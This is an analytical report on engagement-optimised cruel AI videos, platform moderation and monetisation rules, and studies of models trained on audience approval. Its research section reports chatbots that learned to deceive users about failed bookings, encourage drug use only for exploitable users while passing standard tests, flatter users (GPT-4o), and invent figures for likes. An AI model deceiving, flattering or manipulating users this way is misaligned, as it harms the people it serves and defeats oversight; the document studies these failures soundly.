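Meta's rules have another gap for videos without nudity. Meta limits some sexualized imagery to adults instead of removing it, and the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* records Meta's explanation that this reflects a "fundamental commitment to expression". An age limit may be reasonable for a suggestive video of an adult, but it leaves clips that sexualize children visible to adults, who are the audience that causes concern. The law has had a similar gap. In 2024, Stealth Optional's *Instagram AI push leads to perverts lusting over generated kids*, summarizing a *Forbes* investigation, noted that some suggestive AI images of children were technically legal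 because the children were fake and not nude. TikTok and Meta deleted the posts that *Forbes* had cited.

Makers can also present abuse as a moral lesson. A caption that condemns a cruel stepmother makes the video look like a warning, and platforms often leave disturbing material up when someone shares it to raise awareness. That exception has a purpose for real footage, because a video of a beating may be the only evidence of a crime. A generated video provides no such evidence, so a moderator could reasonably ignore the caption and judge whether the lesson takes up more of the video than the abuse does.

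Clearer rules would help, but Meta has also failed to enforce rules that are already clear. Sexual imagery of children breaks its policies and American law. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 paid advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that contained it, most of them altered with AI. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports that the advertisements reached over 29,000 people. Meta had removed about half by 1 September and took down the rest after learning of the findings. Because Meta was paid to show these advertisements, it had more reason to check them than ordinary posts.

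In mid-September the Oversight Board called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). The Board asked Meta to prioritize user reports of AI content. That could also help with the child-abuse videos, but only if reviewers have a rule that covers invented children.

### Where each response enters the selection loop

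Platforms and regulators have tried several remedies, most of them aimed at AI slop in general. These remedies act at different points in the cycle of publishing, counting views and copying.

| Response | What it changes for makers | An obvious way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing videos or accounts | The audience disappears, and so does an example to copy | Open another account |
| Withdrawing advertising money | A popular video earns less | Sell courses or products, or move to another platform |
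| Asking viewers to rate videos | A video that holds attention may still lose distribution | Make the pictures look better |
| Labels and a setting for less AI content | Fewer people see AI videos | Leave off the label |
| Review before publication, as in China | Some videos never reach a test audience | Change the characters or the keywords |

None of these makes cruelty less attractive to viewers. They can only change who sees it and what a maker gains from that.

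### YouTube's rules on pay

YouTube has relied most on withdrawing money. It now has three overlapping sets of guidance that could apply to a cruel AI video:

| Date | Change | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | "Repetitious content" became "inauthentic content" | Repetitive or mass-produced videos |
| March 2026 | Wider limits on advertising beside shocking content | Young-looking characters in distress, with gore or similar shocks |
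| July 2026 | "Inauthentic content" became "generic or repetitive content", alongside a category for "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos | Templates, and formulas that manipulate viewers' emotions |

YouTube's 2025 change to its inauthentic content policy did not address cruelty, so a creator who wrote a new and horrible story every day would not have broken the rule. YouTube called the change a minor update and said that the videos it covered had never been eligible for payment. Creators worried that it would bar them from using AI, but PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes* explains that original work made with AI tools could still earn money.

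The March 2026 rule comes much closer. YouTube denies advertising revenue to shocking content about distressed subjects who seem young, "whether human or non-human". This wording covers fictional victims, so a cartoon kitten counts as much as a child. The rule would apply to many of the 2025 cat videos in which gore followed a cheerful opening. However, it describes distress combined with shock or disgust, and gives body parts and gore as examples, so a bloodless video of parents starving a kitten might not qualify.

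In July 2026 YouTube described a category of off-putting videos that includes emotionally manipulative ones, such as footage that puts an animal in danger so that somebody can rescue it. Channels built on this formula can lose their pay whether or not they use AI. Matt Halprin, who leads YouTube's trust and safety work, explained in TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* that viewers had told the company they found such videos off-putting and that "they don't want to come back to that channel, or maybe even the platform". This supports the explanation that a video can collect views for its maker while reducing the time people later spend watching the platform.

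The July guidance probably did not change much by itself. Tubefilter quotes a YouTube spokesperson who said it was "not a new policy" and was meant to give creators clearer feedback. If reviewers apply the same standards as before, the guidance will affect only creators who read it and change their videos. Some will make gentler videos, and others will learn which features to avoid.

Withdrawing pay also works only if the withdrawal lasts. The best evidence on this comes from research on false news on Facebook. The Social Science Research Council's *(De)monetizing Repeat Disinformers* examines 290 Facebook pages that fact-checkers had flagged at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. Of the accounts that lost their pay, 84% got it back, more than half of them in under a month and some in two days. Meta applied the restrictions to one payment programme at a time, so an account that lost access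 to one could still earn money from another.

A penalty that a maker can wait out is mostly a small business expense. If a page loses one month's pay a year, it needs only about 9% more views in the other eleven months to make up the difference. A maker who believed that cruelty would bring 20% more views would still expect to come out ahead. YouTube may enforce its rules more strictly than this, and reviewers may treat cruelty differently from false news.

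Under the new guidance, creators are also more likely to lose income than to have videos removed, according to TechRepublic. A creator who sells courses could still advertise them with the view count of a video that stays online but that the platform doesn't pay for.

### Removed channels, viewer surveys and faceless creators

In January 2026, YouTube also terminated 16 channels, which together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). Losing a channel is a far harsher penalty than a month without pay, and other makers have probably noticed.

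The effect on what people watch is harder to see. YouTube Shorts alone gets over 200 billion views a day, so it collects as many views in about 34 minutes as the 16 channels did in their lifetimes. Removing the channels could still matter if many smaller makers had been copying them, but those makers already knew the formula. Repeating Kapwing's October 2025 count on YouTube would be a simple way to check whether slop had become less common, but it would not show whether cruelty had, because the removals were part of a campaign against slop.

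YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much a video resembles AI slop. If enough viewers rate a popular video as slop, YouTube could stop showing it widely before other creators see it as a success.

Asking viewers whether a video looks like slop doesn't reliably measure cruelty, because they might truthfully say no to a beautifully animated video of a child being humiliated and yes to a crude but kind cartoon. Small children can't answer at all. Asking people whether they want to see more videos of the same kind would come closer to measuring cruelty, but it would miss cruelty that viewers approve of, as in the immigration-arrest clips.

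The surveys could also penalize the wrong people. If 21% of videos are slop, as in Kapwing's sample, and viewers flag 80% of these and 10% of the rest, then out of 1,000 videos they would flag 168 that are slop and 79 that are not. Almost a third of the flagged videos would not be slop.

Constantin reports that creators who never appear on camera complain that YouTube's recommender now favours hosts who show their faces and penalizes faceless videos even when they are made entirely by people. Many of these creators have run such channels for years because they value their privacy or prefer the style. TechNews' *YouTube 加強審核 AI 垃圾內容，不露臉創作者慘遭池魚之殃* (2026) also describes stricter treatment of faceless videos. Fewer recommendations reduce creators' views and advertising income.

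These accounts come from creators who lost views, which can happen for many reasons. YouTube could test their complaint by comparing faceless human-made channels with similar ones that have a visible host, before and after the change. If the creators are right, YouTube is penalizing the wrong feature, because a missing face is almost no evidence of whether a video is cruel, and a cheap generator can add a face.

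Constantin also mentions a worry that Google will train its own video models on the survey answers, which were collected to demote bad videos.

In August 2026 YouTube announced a new way of counting views, which may change the number that video makers use to choose what to copy. *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026) reports that creators feared a flood of cheap AI videos. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a view. Counting a glance would make a shocking first second more valuable, while requiring longer viewing would favour videos that hold attention.

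### TikTok's labels and China's campaigns

TikTok has left more of the choice to viewers. It requires people to label realistic AI content, and in November 2025 it said it was testing a slider that would let users ask for less AI video. Unlike YouTube's penalties, the slider does not hurt creators whose audiences like AI videos.

A setting like this depends on recognizing AI content. A filter that relied only on labels would have let through more than half of the posts AI Forensics checked, although TikTok may use other signals too, and labelling may have improved since. Kapwing's later TikTok count describes an ordinary feed, so it is not evidence against the slider. Researchers could test the slider by opening pairs of identical accounts, turning it down on one account in each pair, and comparing what TikTok shows each account.

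Even a perfect AI-content slider would filter out videos for being AI-generated, whether or not they were cruel. Someone who turned it down to avoid cruelty would lose AI videos of kittens learning to swim but still see filmed animal abuse. People who wanted violent AI videos would leave the slider alone, so the makers of those videos would mostly lose viewers who would have skipped them anyway.

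In January 2026, China's broadcasting regulator ran a month-long campaign against AI videos that distort famous television dramas. It also told platforms to remove cartoons that make children's favourite characters violent or grotesque. The Chinese term for these, roughly "cult cartoons", is the one people in China had used for the Elsagate videos. The campaign targeted disturbing content directly, whereas YouTube's 2025 policy was about repetition.

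Chinese regulators can also require review before a video goes online. This is the earliest anyone can interrupt the loop, because a video that never reaches a test audience has no view count to encourage copies. Prior review is a powerful tool, but it heavily restricts free expression. It can block satire or a sad story about poverty as well as a cartoon of a murdered kitten, and makers have little chance to contest the decision.

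Enforcement had mixed results. In May 2026 the drama platform Hongguo removed a large number of videos, whether or not they were cruel. But dramas with fruit characters, full of abandonment and revenge, had spread in China within weeks of the January campaign. One Chinese maker said the fruit versions were more likely to stay up. If so, pressure on dramas with human characters moved the same plots to fruit. The overall amount of cruelty may still have fallen, but we can't tell from the number of deleted videos.

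### Whether a well-made cruel video would pass

Most of these measures target low-effort production. A rule against templated videos doesn't distinguish cruel ones from harmless ones, and it may penalize the harmless ones more. Mark Lawrence I Garilao's kitten clips, for example, reuse characters and a similar joke, so a strict reviewer could call them generic. The same rule would allow a carefully made, original film of a father tormenting a child.

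YouTube's March and July 2026 guidance is better targeted, but if the film contains no gore and ends with the father's arrest, it would probably escape the advertising limit on gore and could arguably escape the July category too. OutlierKit's *YouTube Updates July 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools to creators, describes that category as covering shock value "with no narrative payoff". If reviewers read the rule that way, an arrest in the last ten seconds might be enough for the film to keep its ad revenue.

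But in YouTube's own example, a staged animal rescue is grounds for withholding pay even though the animal gets out. The problem is that somebody created the suffering to make the rescue worth watching. By that reasoning, the arrest would not excuse the film about the father either, but a great deal of respectable drama also invents suffering so that relief can follow. A reviewer would have to judge, thousands of times a day, how much of a video's appeal lies in the torment.

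If a rule excuses cruelty when the rest of the video is good, makers will probably add just enough plot and polish to qualify, as in the model by Immorlica and colleagues. A chatbot can write an arrest scene in seconds. Some videos would become better stories, but others would keep the same two minutes of abuse and add an ending that many viewers never reach.

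## Language models trained on audience approval, 2024 to 2026

Unlike a content farm, a developer who trains a model on audience approval changes the model itself. Since 2024 researchers have run several tests comparing language models before and after such training. Language models cost less to train than video generators, and their output is easier to score. The tests measured things close to cruelty, such as toxic language, encouragement of dangerous behaviour and willingness to help with harmful requests, but none measured cruelty itself. Most also measured truthfulness.

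### Chatbots rated by simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a chatbot learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The chatbot talked with users played by a language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers then adjusted the chatbot toward the answers with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, and repeated the cycle with the new version.

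In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them to give in. In another, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

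The experiment shows that a fairly simple training method can find whatever an audience rewards and quickly override the model's earlier safety training. It doesn't show how many real people would reward bad advice, because the researchers set up the simulated users to reward it.

Williams and colleagues then used a more realistic audience, in which most users rewarded sensible advice and only 2% rewarded encouragement to do something harmful. The model learned to give that encouragement to the 2% and ordinary advice to everyone else. It distinguished the groups by how users described themselves, and could still do so when the researchers removed the hints that some users were gullible.

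A producer who posts one video for everybody has to please the average viewer, so a small minority with a taste for cruelty may not affect what gets made. A model that adapts to each user can cater to that minority separately, which also makes the problem harder to find. A tester who tries 50 random user profiles has a 36% chance of missing a 2% minority, and needs about 150 profiles to reduce that chance to 5%. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change even when every user rewarded harmful answers, and when only 2% did, the scores were the same as before training.

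The researchers tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the obvious offence but left the incentive in place. A rule against gore has the same problem if video makers can switch to bloodless torment.

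### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A similar but milder problem affected a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

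OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which it added to the model's other reward signals. It had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It thought the user ratings had probably increased the shift toward flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

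Before the release, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. The checks it required before a release did not include a test for flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

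OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish the underlying data, so we can't tell how flattering the model would have been without the ratings. But these ratings came from real people, unlike the feedback in Williams and colleagues' study, and the episode shows that users can approve of a model's answers while its general behaviour gets worse. YouTube described a similar gap with lurid videos.

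### Moloch's Bargain, step by step

The experiment that most resembles a content farm is by El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. The name comes from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou, who work at Stanford University, trained two models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win elections and attract likes on social media. The social media task worked like this:

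1. The researchers gave the model a news article and asked for a post that would get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts.
2. The model wrote two posts about the article.
3. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies. Each chose the post they would like and explained why.
4. The researchers trained the model to reproduce the post that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In the version that usually worked best, they also trained it to predict the 20 explanations.
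5. After training on 1,024 articles, they tested the model on 1,024 new ones.

This is a small version of the selection loop, except that the winning post changes the model's weights instead of a producer's next prompt. The audience was rather odd, because the biographies came from a dataset that includes fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

After training, Qwen's posts beat the untrained version's 57.5% of the time, and Llama's did 52.4% of the time. GPT-4o, a larger model than the one that simulated the audience, then checked the posts for two problems. The table shows the results for the version that was also trained on the explanations.

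| Problem | Model | Before training | After training | Posts out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | 17, then 49 |
| Disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | 80, then 57 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16, then 19 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | Llama | 0.98% | 1.37% | 10, then 14 |

El and Zou report "188.6% more disinformation" on social media in their summary. This figure is Qwen's increase of 3.13 percentage points divided by its starting rate of 1.66%. About 32 more posts in 1,024 contained disinformation, and over 95% still contained none. For Llama, which started from a higher rate, 32 more posts would have been a 40% increase. Disinformation from Llama fell, which the summary does not mention.

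GPT-4o counted any number or quantity that did not appear in the article as "disinformation", which is also a strong word for it. In one example, an article about a bombing in Pakistan reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. This check treats a rounded figure the same as an invented massacre, and it misses false statements that contain no numbers. Nobody measured whether the invented figures tended to make the news more shocking.

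Qwen's rise from 17 posts to 49 is too large to be chance variation in the posts it wrote. The rise in harmful encouragement, from 16 posts to 19, could easily be chance. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Qwen's posts three times, it flagged 15, 20 and 14 of them, so its counts for the same posts varied by more than the supposed effect. GPT-4o may also have missed many cases. In a small check, it recognized only six of the ten examples of harmful encouragement that human annotators found.

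### A different audience and a test with people

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home, instead of by biographies. Qwen's disinformation rate rose again, from 2.70% to 4.79%, when the model learned from the explanations, but fell to 2.38% when it learned only from the winning posts. Encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly on average across the two models and two training methods.

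The repeat also casts doubt on Llama's improvement. Before training, its disinformation rate was 7.78% in the first experiment and 5.86% in the repeat. Since the instructions did not mention an audience and the model had not yet learned from one, this difference is probably due to chance in what the model wrote. It is nearly as large as the fall from 7.78% to 5.53% after training, so training may not have made Llama more truthful. This objection is weaker for Qwen, because 4.79% is well above both of its starting rates.

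The most consistent change was in the election speeches, where populist language rose for both models, with both audiences and both training methods. In the first experiment, the share of speeches containing it rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. One candidate was described as a defender of the Constitution before training and as an opponent of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it afterward. The check counted charged phrases such as "take back", which are not necessarily cruel. But the example fits what Milli and colleagues found on Twitter, where people wanted to keep seeing attacks on their political opponents.

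Real people judged only the sales task. El and Zou recruited 40 participants, kept the 38 who passed attention checks, and showed them pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training. The participants preferred the later version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make advertising copy more appealing to humans. It doesn't show whether people would also prefer the posts with invented figures, and El and Zou note that real users might recognize such figures and penalize them.

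The simulated audience saw the two posts but not the article, so it could hardly have detected an invented number. Inventing one brought the model no penalty and might make a post more vivid. The only protection was the instruction to stay faithful to the facts, and training rewarded the model whether or not it obeyed.

### KARMA and the votes of Reddit users

The next experiment used real votes instead of simulated likes. For *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) collected about 400,000 comments from some 14,000 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. They labelled a comment successful if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. They trained a reward model to predict success from the text of the conversation, and it was right about 71% of the time.

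Scott and Roberts used this reward model to train six language models, with a KL penalty to discourage each model from moving away from its original output. They trained each model once on ordinary chatbot conversations and once on Reddit conversations. Because the reward model was the same, comparing the two versions shows how much the prompts matter. In the table, lower is better for toxicity, and closer to zero is better for truthfulness.

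| Model | Toxicity: before | After ordinary prompts | After Reddit prompts | Truthfulness: before | After ordinary prompts | After Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama-8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
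| Pythia-1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

With ordinary prompts, toxicity fell for five of the six models and was almost unchanged for Llama. With Reddit prompts, it rose for Llama and both Falcon models but fell for all three Pythia models. Training on predicted votes therefore raised or lowered toxicity depending on the model and the conversations it practised on.

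With ordinary prompts, all six models became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The three Pythia models improved with Reddit prompts, although Scott and Roberts conclude that factual accuracy fell in all conditions. I am wary of that improvement because two of the Pythia models ended with almost identical scores (−5.435 and −5.436), even though one has about 14 times as many parameters as the other. Training may have damaged both in the same way instead of making them truthful.

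Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, fell for every model under both kinds of prompt, but by at most three percentage points. Scott and Roberts take this as a sign that the models had not simply lost factual knowledge. They suggest that Reddit users reward comments that repeat popular misconceptions, and that the models picked up this preference through the reward model. But they don't explain the scale of the truthfulness scores, so it is unclear how many more false answers a drop from −23 to −36 represents.

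The fall in toxicity is less surprising given that Reddit readers can downvote a comment they find vile, which lowers its score. Scott and Roberts had also removed explicit material from their data. Their results are therefore evidence about training on approval, and they may not carry over to a signal such as watch time, which a disgusted viewer still raises by watching to the end.

Scott and Roberts also built a more accurate reward model by including each comment's community and posting time as inputs. Training with it raised Falcon-1B's toxicity to 0.100, compared with 0.058 before any training and 0.041 with the less accurate reward model. (The corresponding figure for Pythia-1B is negative, which makes no sense for a toxicity score and is probably a misprint.) They think the reward model had learned where and when comments do well rather than what makes a reply suitable. A reward model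 that predicts engagement more accurately therefore isn't necessarily better to train on.

### The "brain rot" experiment

Popular posts can also affect a model without serving as a reward. Developers train language models to predict text from the internet, which may include the most popular posts. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of further training on such posts. The "junk" tweets were short and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The comparison tweets were long and had none. The researchers trained four models, each on about 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from one kind of tweet or the other, and then gave them standard training in following instructions.

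Llama 3 8B, one of the models, scored 57.2% on a school science test after training on the junk tweets and 72.1% after training on the comparison tweets. After the junk tweets, it often answered without working through the problem and gave more harmful answers to dangerous requests. Further training on 50,000 instructions repaired only part of the damage.

These results attracted attention partly because Llama's "psychopathy" score on a personality questionnaire reached 75.7 out of 100. But training on the long, unpopular tweets also raised the score, from 2.2 to 39.7, so about half of the increase didn't depend on popular posts. The result also can't support a claim about language models in general, because the other three models scored 1.1, 2.1 and 12.2 after junk training.

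Additional experiments by Xing and colleagues make it easier to see what caused the harmful answers. GPT-4o rated how harmful Llama's responses to dangerous requests were after different kinds of further training:

| Further training on | Harm score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No further tweets or web pages | 61.4 |
| Long tweets with no engagement | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages | 75.2 |
| Randomly chosen tweets | 83.1 |
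| Short, very popular tweets | 88.8 |

Training on random tweets did about four fifths as much damage as training on the junk, although fewer than 3% of tweets in the source data were popular enough to count as junk. Most of the harm therefore can't have come from popularity. When the researchers tested shortness and popularity separately, selecting short tweets raised the harm score by 28.6 points, while selecting popular ones raised it by only 6.4. Popularity had the larger effect on reasoning, lowering accuracy by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for shortness.

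The researchers have toned down some of their claims. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, the version submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, said the experiments were run "to causally isolate data quality". The revision drops this phrase, removes the exclamation mark from the title, and adds the subtitle "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X". The new title is a fairer description. The experiment shows that training a chatbot on short tweets makes it worse, and that popular tweets do somewhat more damage, but it is weak evidence that engagement itself makes a model more willing to do harm.

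### Why truthfulness suffers more reliably than kindness

Across these experiments, training on approval harmed truthfulness more often than kindness. In *KARMA*, truthfulness fell in nine of twelve comparisons, while toxicity rose in four, one of them by a trivial amount. In *Moloch's Bargain*, the clear change in the social media posts was that Qwen invented figures, while encouragement of harmful behaviour hardly changed. There are exceptions in both directions, and the tests use such different scales that we can't say which loss was larger.

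A plausible reason is that people can judge a text's tone just by reading it, but usually can't check its facts. The users in the booking experiment never saw the error message, El and Zou's personas never saw the article, and few Reddit users look up a claim before voting on it. A model therefore loses little approval by making false claims, while rudeness gains or loses approval depending on whether the audience enjoys it. This would also explain why the election speeches became more combative and why Williams and colleagues' model encouraged drug use only in users who rewarded it.

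El and Zou could test this explanation by showing the article to half of their simulated audience and checking whether the model still learned to invent figures when its judges could catch them.

If this explanation is right, cruelty should behave more like rudeness than like falsehood, because viewers can see that a kitten is suffering without checking anything. A generator trained on approval would become crueler or gentler depending on whether its audience likes cruelty. Watch time is a more worrying signal because it has no equivalent of a downvote. None of these experiments trained a model on it.

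Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could ask a model for short stories about a family of cats, then train one copy of the model on the stories readers rate highly and another on the stories readers finish. They could then count how many of the stories each copy writes depend on a kitten's misery.

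## Engagement as a reward for image and video generators, 2025 to 2026

Companies that sell advertising already train generative models on what people click. Clicks are easy to record and close to what advertisers pay for, so these companies' systems are more advanced than any known in entertainment. The published systems write ad text, choose backgrounds for product pictures and plan short videos, and several have run on real audiences.

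### Advertising text trained on clicks

The best-documented case is AdLlama, a language model that Meta built to rewrite advertisers' text, which Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. An advertiser types a line about, say, a bookshop, and the tool suggests other versions. Meta's earlier model had only learned to imitate good examples. To make AdLlama, the researchers gave it further training in two steps:

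1. They collected about seven million pairs of past ads that differed only in their main text, and fitted a reward model to predict which ad in each pair had the higher click rate.
2. AdLlama wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring text more likely. The researchers added a KL penalty, as in *KARMA*, and a charge for long text.

The reward model picked the right ad in only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% by chance, but that was enough to be useful. In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. Those with AdLlama had click rates 6.7% higher, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. They also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, so they seem to have liked what AdLlama wrote.

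When training ran too long, the reward model's scores kept rising but the ad text became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose a version from earlier in training, using a second reward model and some human ratings. They caught the problem because repetition in an ad is easy to see. They did not report whether the ads had become more alarming or unkind, which would be harder to spot one ad at a time.

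### Product pictures and video ads

Shopping companies have done something similar with pictures. Yang and Yuan (2024), of the online marketplace Shopee, described a cycle of generating and scoring pictures in *A New Creative Generation Pipeline for Click-Through Rate with Stable Diffusion Model*. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Chinese retailer JD.com, published *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*. In their system, a language model that can also read images writes a description of a background, and an image generator paints it behind the product. A reward model then compares two pictures and predicts which would get more clicks.

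In the experiment at JD.com, the generator gained predicted clicks but produced fewer backgrounds that suited the products. Advertising professionals judged 84.2% of the backgrounds suitable before training on clicks, but only 59.7% after five passes through the training data. The researchers give the example of a sporty background, which might sell running shoes, appearing behind cosmetics. When they added a training term that rewarded attention to the product itself, the share fell only to 79.8%.

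In September 2026, *AgenticGen*, by Bu, Song and colleagues at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, extended the method to video. It describes a model that plans advertisements for TikTok. The model chooses a strategy, such as re-editing the seller's footage or generating new scenes, and writes detailed instructions for a video generator and editing software to carry out. For some ads, the model looks up top-performing videos and writes a storyboard that imitates their narrative, so the system includes the copying step of the selection loop.

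To learn which plans worked, the researchers made 12 videos for each product and showed them to TikTok users at random. They counted a video only after at least 1,000 showings, then paired the best of the 12 with the worst. Much of the difference within a pair is luck. If all 12 videos had a true click rate of 3%, the best would typically score about 3.9% and the worst 2.1% after 1,000 showings each. Most of that luck averages out across the million pairs. Their reward model picked the better-performing video in a pair 61% of the time. In a live test, training the system on this feedback raised the click rate by 2.7% and the rate of purchases and other conversions by 2.6%.

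Both the JD.com and TikTok systems use clicks to train the model that writes the instructions, and leave the model that draws the pictures unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that changing the description affected a picture much more than retraining the image generator did. A company could therefore steer a video generator toward whatever gets clicks without retraining it, by using a trained planner to write its instructions.

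### Simulated viewers

Live feedback is slow because somebody has to show each video to a thousand people, so some researchers replace the people with a model of them. *DiffAuction* (2026) studies generated pictures that contain several advertisers' products. One model describes the picture, and a language model estimates how likely people are to click on each product, based on things like how prominent the product is and how well it fits the scene. An auction uses these estimates to choose the picture and set the prices. The researchers checked the estimates against the judgments of ten trained annotators on 1,000 images, not against real clicks.

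*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious simulator. The researchers started with records of 636 million reactions by 2.5 million users of a short-video platform and trained a language model on a sample of them. Given the last 150 videos in a person's history, the model predicts whether that person would like, share, save, dislike or comment on the next one. The researchers then used the simulator's predictions as a reward for a recommender, which chose among existing items. In this test, the reward was a predicted star rating for books, films and local businesses.

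Using the same simulator to train a video generator would, in principle, be a fairly small step. Li and colleagues' reward lets a company choose how much weight each reaction gets. A developer could subtract points for predicted dislikes, which would discourage some cruelty, or ignore dislikes.

One clear advantage of simulated viewers is that no child has to watch a frightening video for the system to learn that it is frightening. But they also remove a safeguard, because when a content farm posts something vile, real viewers report it and journalists may write about it. A generator could produce a million vile videos for a simulated audience without anyone seeing them and complaining.

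### The Sora and Vibes feeds

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI launched feeds of AI videos, each with a generator in the same app. This gave each company what it would need to train a video generator on engagement, though there is no public evidence that either did.

The Sora team listed "RL-sloptimized feeds" among its concerns in OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here*. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training on rewards.) The team said it was not optimizing for time spent in the feed, would periodically ask users about their wellbeing, and would favour videos that people were likely to use as inspiration for their own. According to OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), the ranking could also draw on views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of something. OpenAI said it might remove graphic violence, bullying and low-quality engagement bait from the feed.

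Ranking by inspiration is better than ranking by watch time in one respect, since a person who stares at something horrible may not want to make another. But a remix is also a copy, so a feed that ranks the videos people are most likely to remix highest speeds up the copying step of the selection loop, whatever the videos contain. If users enjoyed remixing humiliating jokes, this ranking would have spread those jokes faster than one based on views.

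OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026, so there was little time to find out. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that the company cited focus and growing demand for computing power, so the closure is not evidence that the ranking policy failed. Some evidence about the content may survive, because the 3.3 million public videos that Coignion and colleagues recorded between February and April were listed with their prompts. Anyone with access to those records could classify the prompts and check whether the share of cruel ones rose over the 54 days.

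In *Introducing Vibes* (2025), Meta promised that its Vibes feed would become more personalized over time and invited users to remix what they saw. *Meta launches Vibes video feed for AI generated content because why not*, from Neowin, reports that viewers can rate a video "Good" or "Bad" and that the app displays the prompt behind each one. Users who want to imitate a popular video can therefore start from its prompt.

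In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI would add "yet another huge corpus of content" to Meta's recommender, according to Engadget's *Meta will add a 'huge corpus' of AI content*. By July 2026 he was describing AI-generated content as a third main source of Instagram posts, after friends and creators, as Benzinga's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Will Create An 'Infinite' Instagram* (2026) reports. These statements are about what Instagram will show, but a company that both generates videos and records reactions to them will have an obvious commercial reason to use those reactions to guide what it generates.

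### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have trained a video generator on watch time and measured violence or abuse in its output before and after, although each part of such a study already exists.

Researchers routinely tune video generators with reward models, but these models reward quality rather than engagement. *RewardVerse* (2026) describes training an open video model, Wan 2.2, to score higher on visual quality alone, then testing whether its other abilities got worse. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) warns that a single score leaves video models prone to exploiting flaws in the reward, and replaces it with a model's answers to many separate questions about each video. If a visual quality score can be exploited this way, watch time surely can be too, because it leaves out much more.

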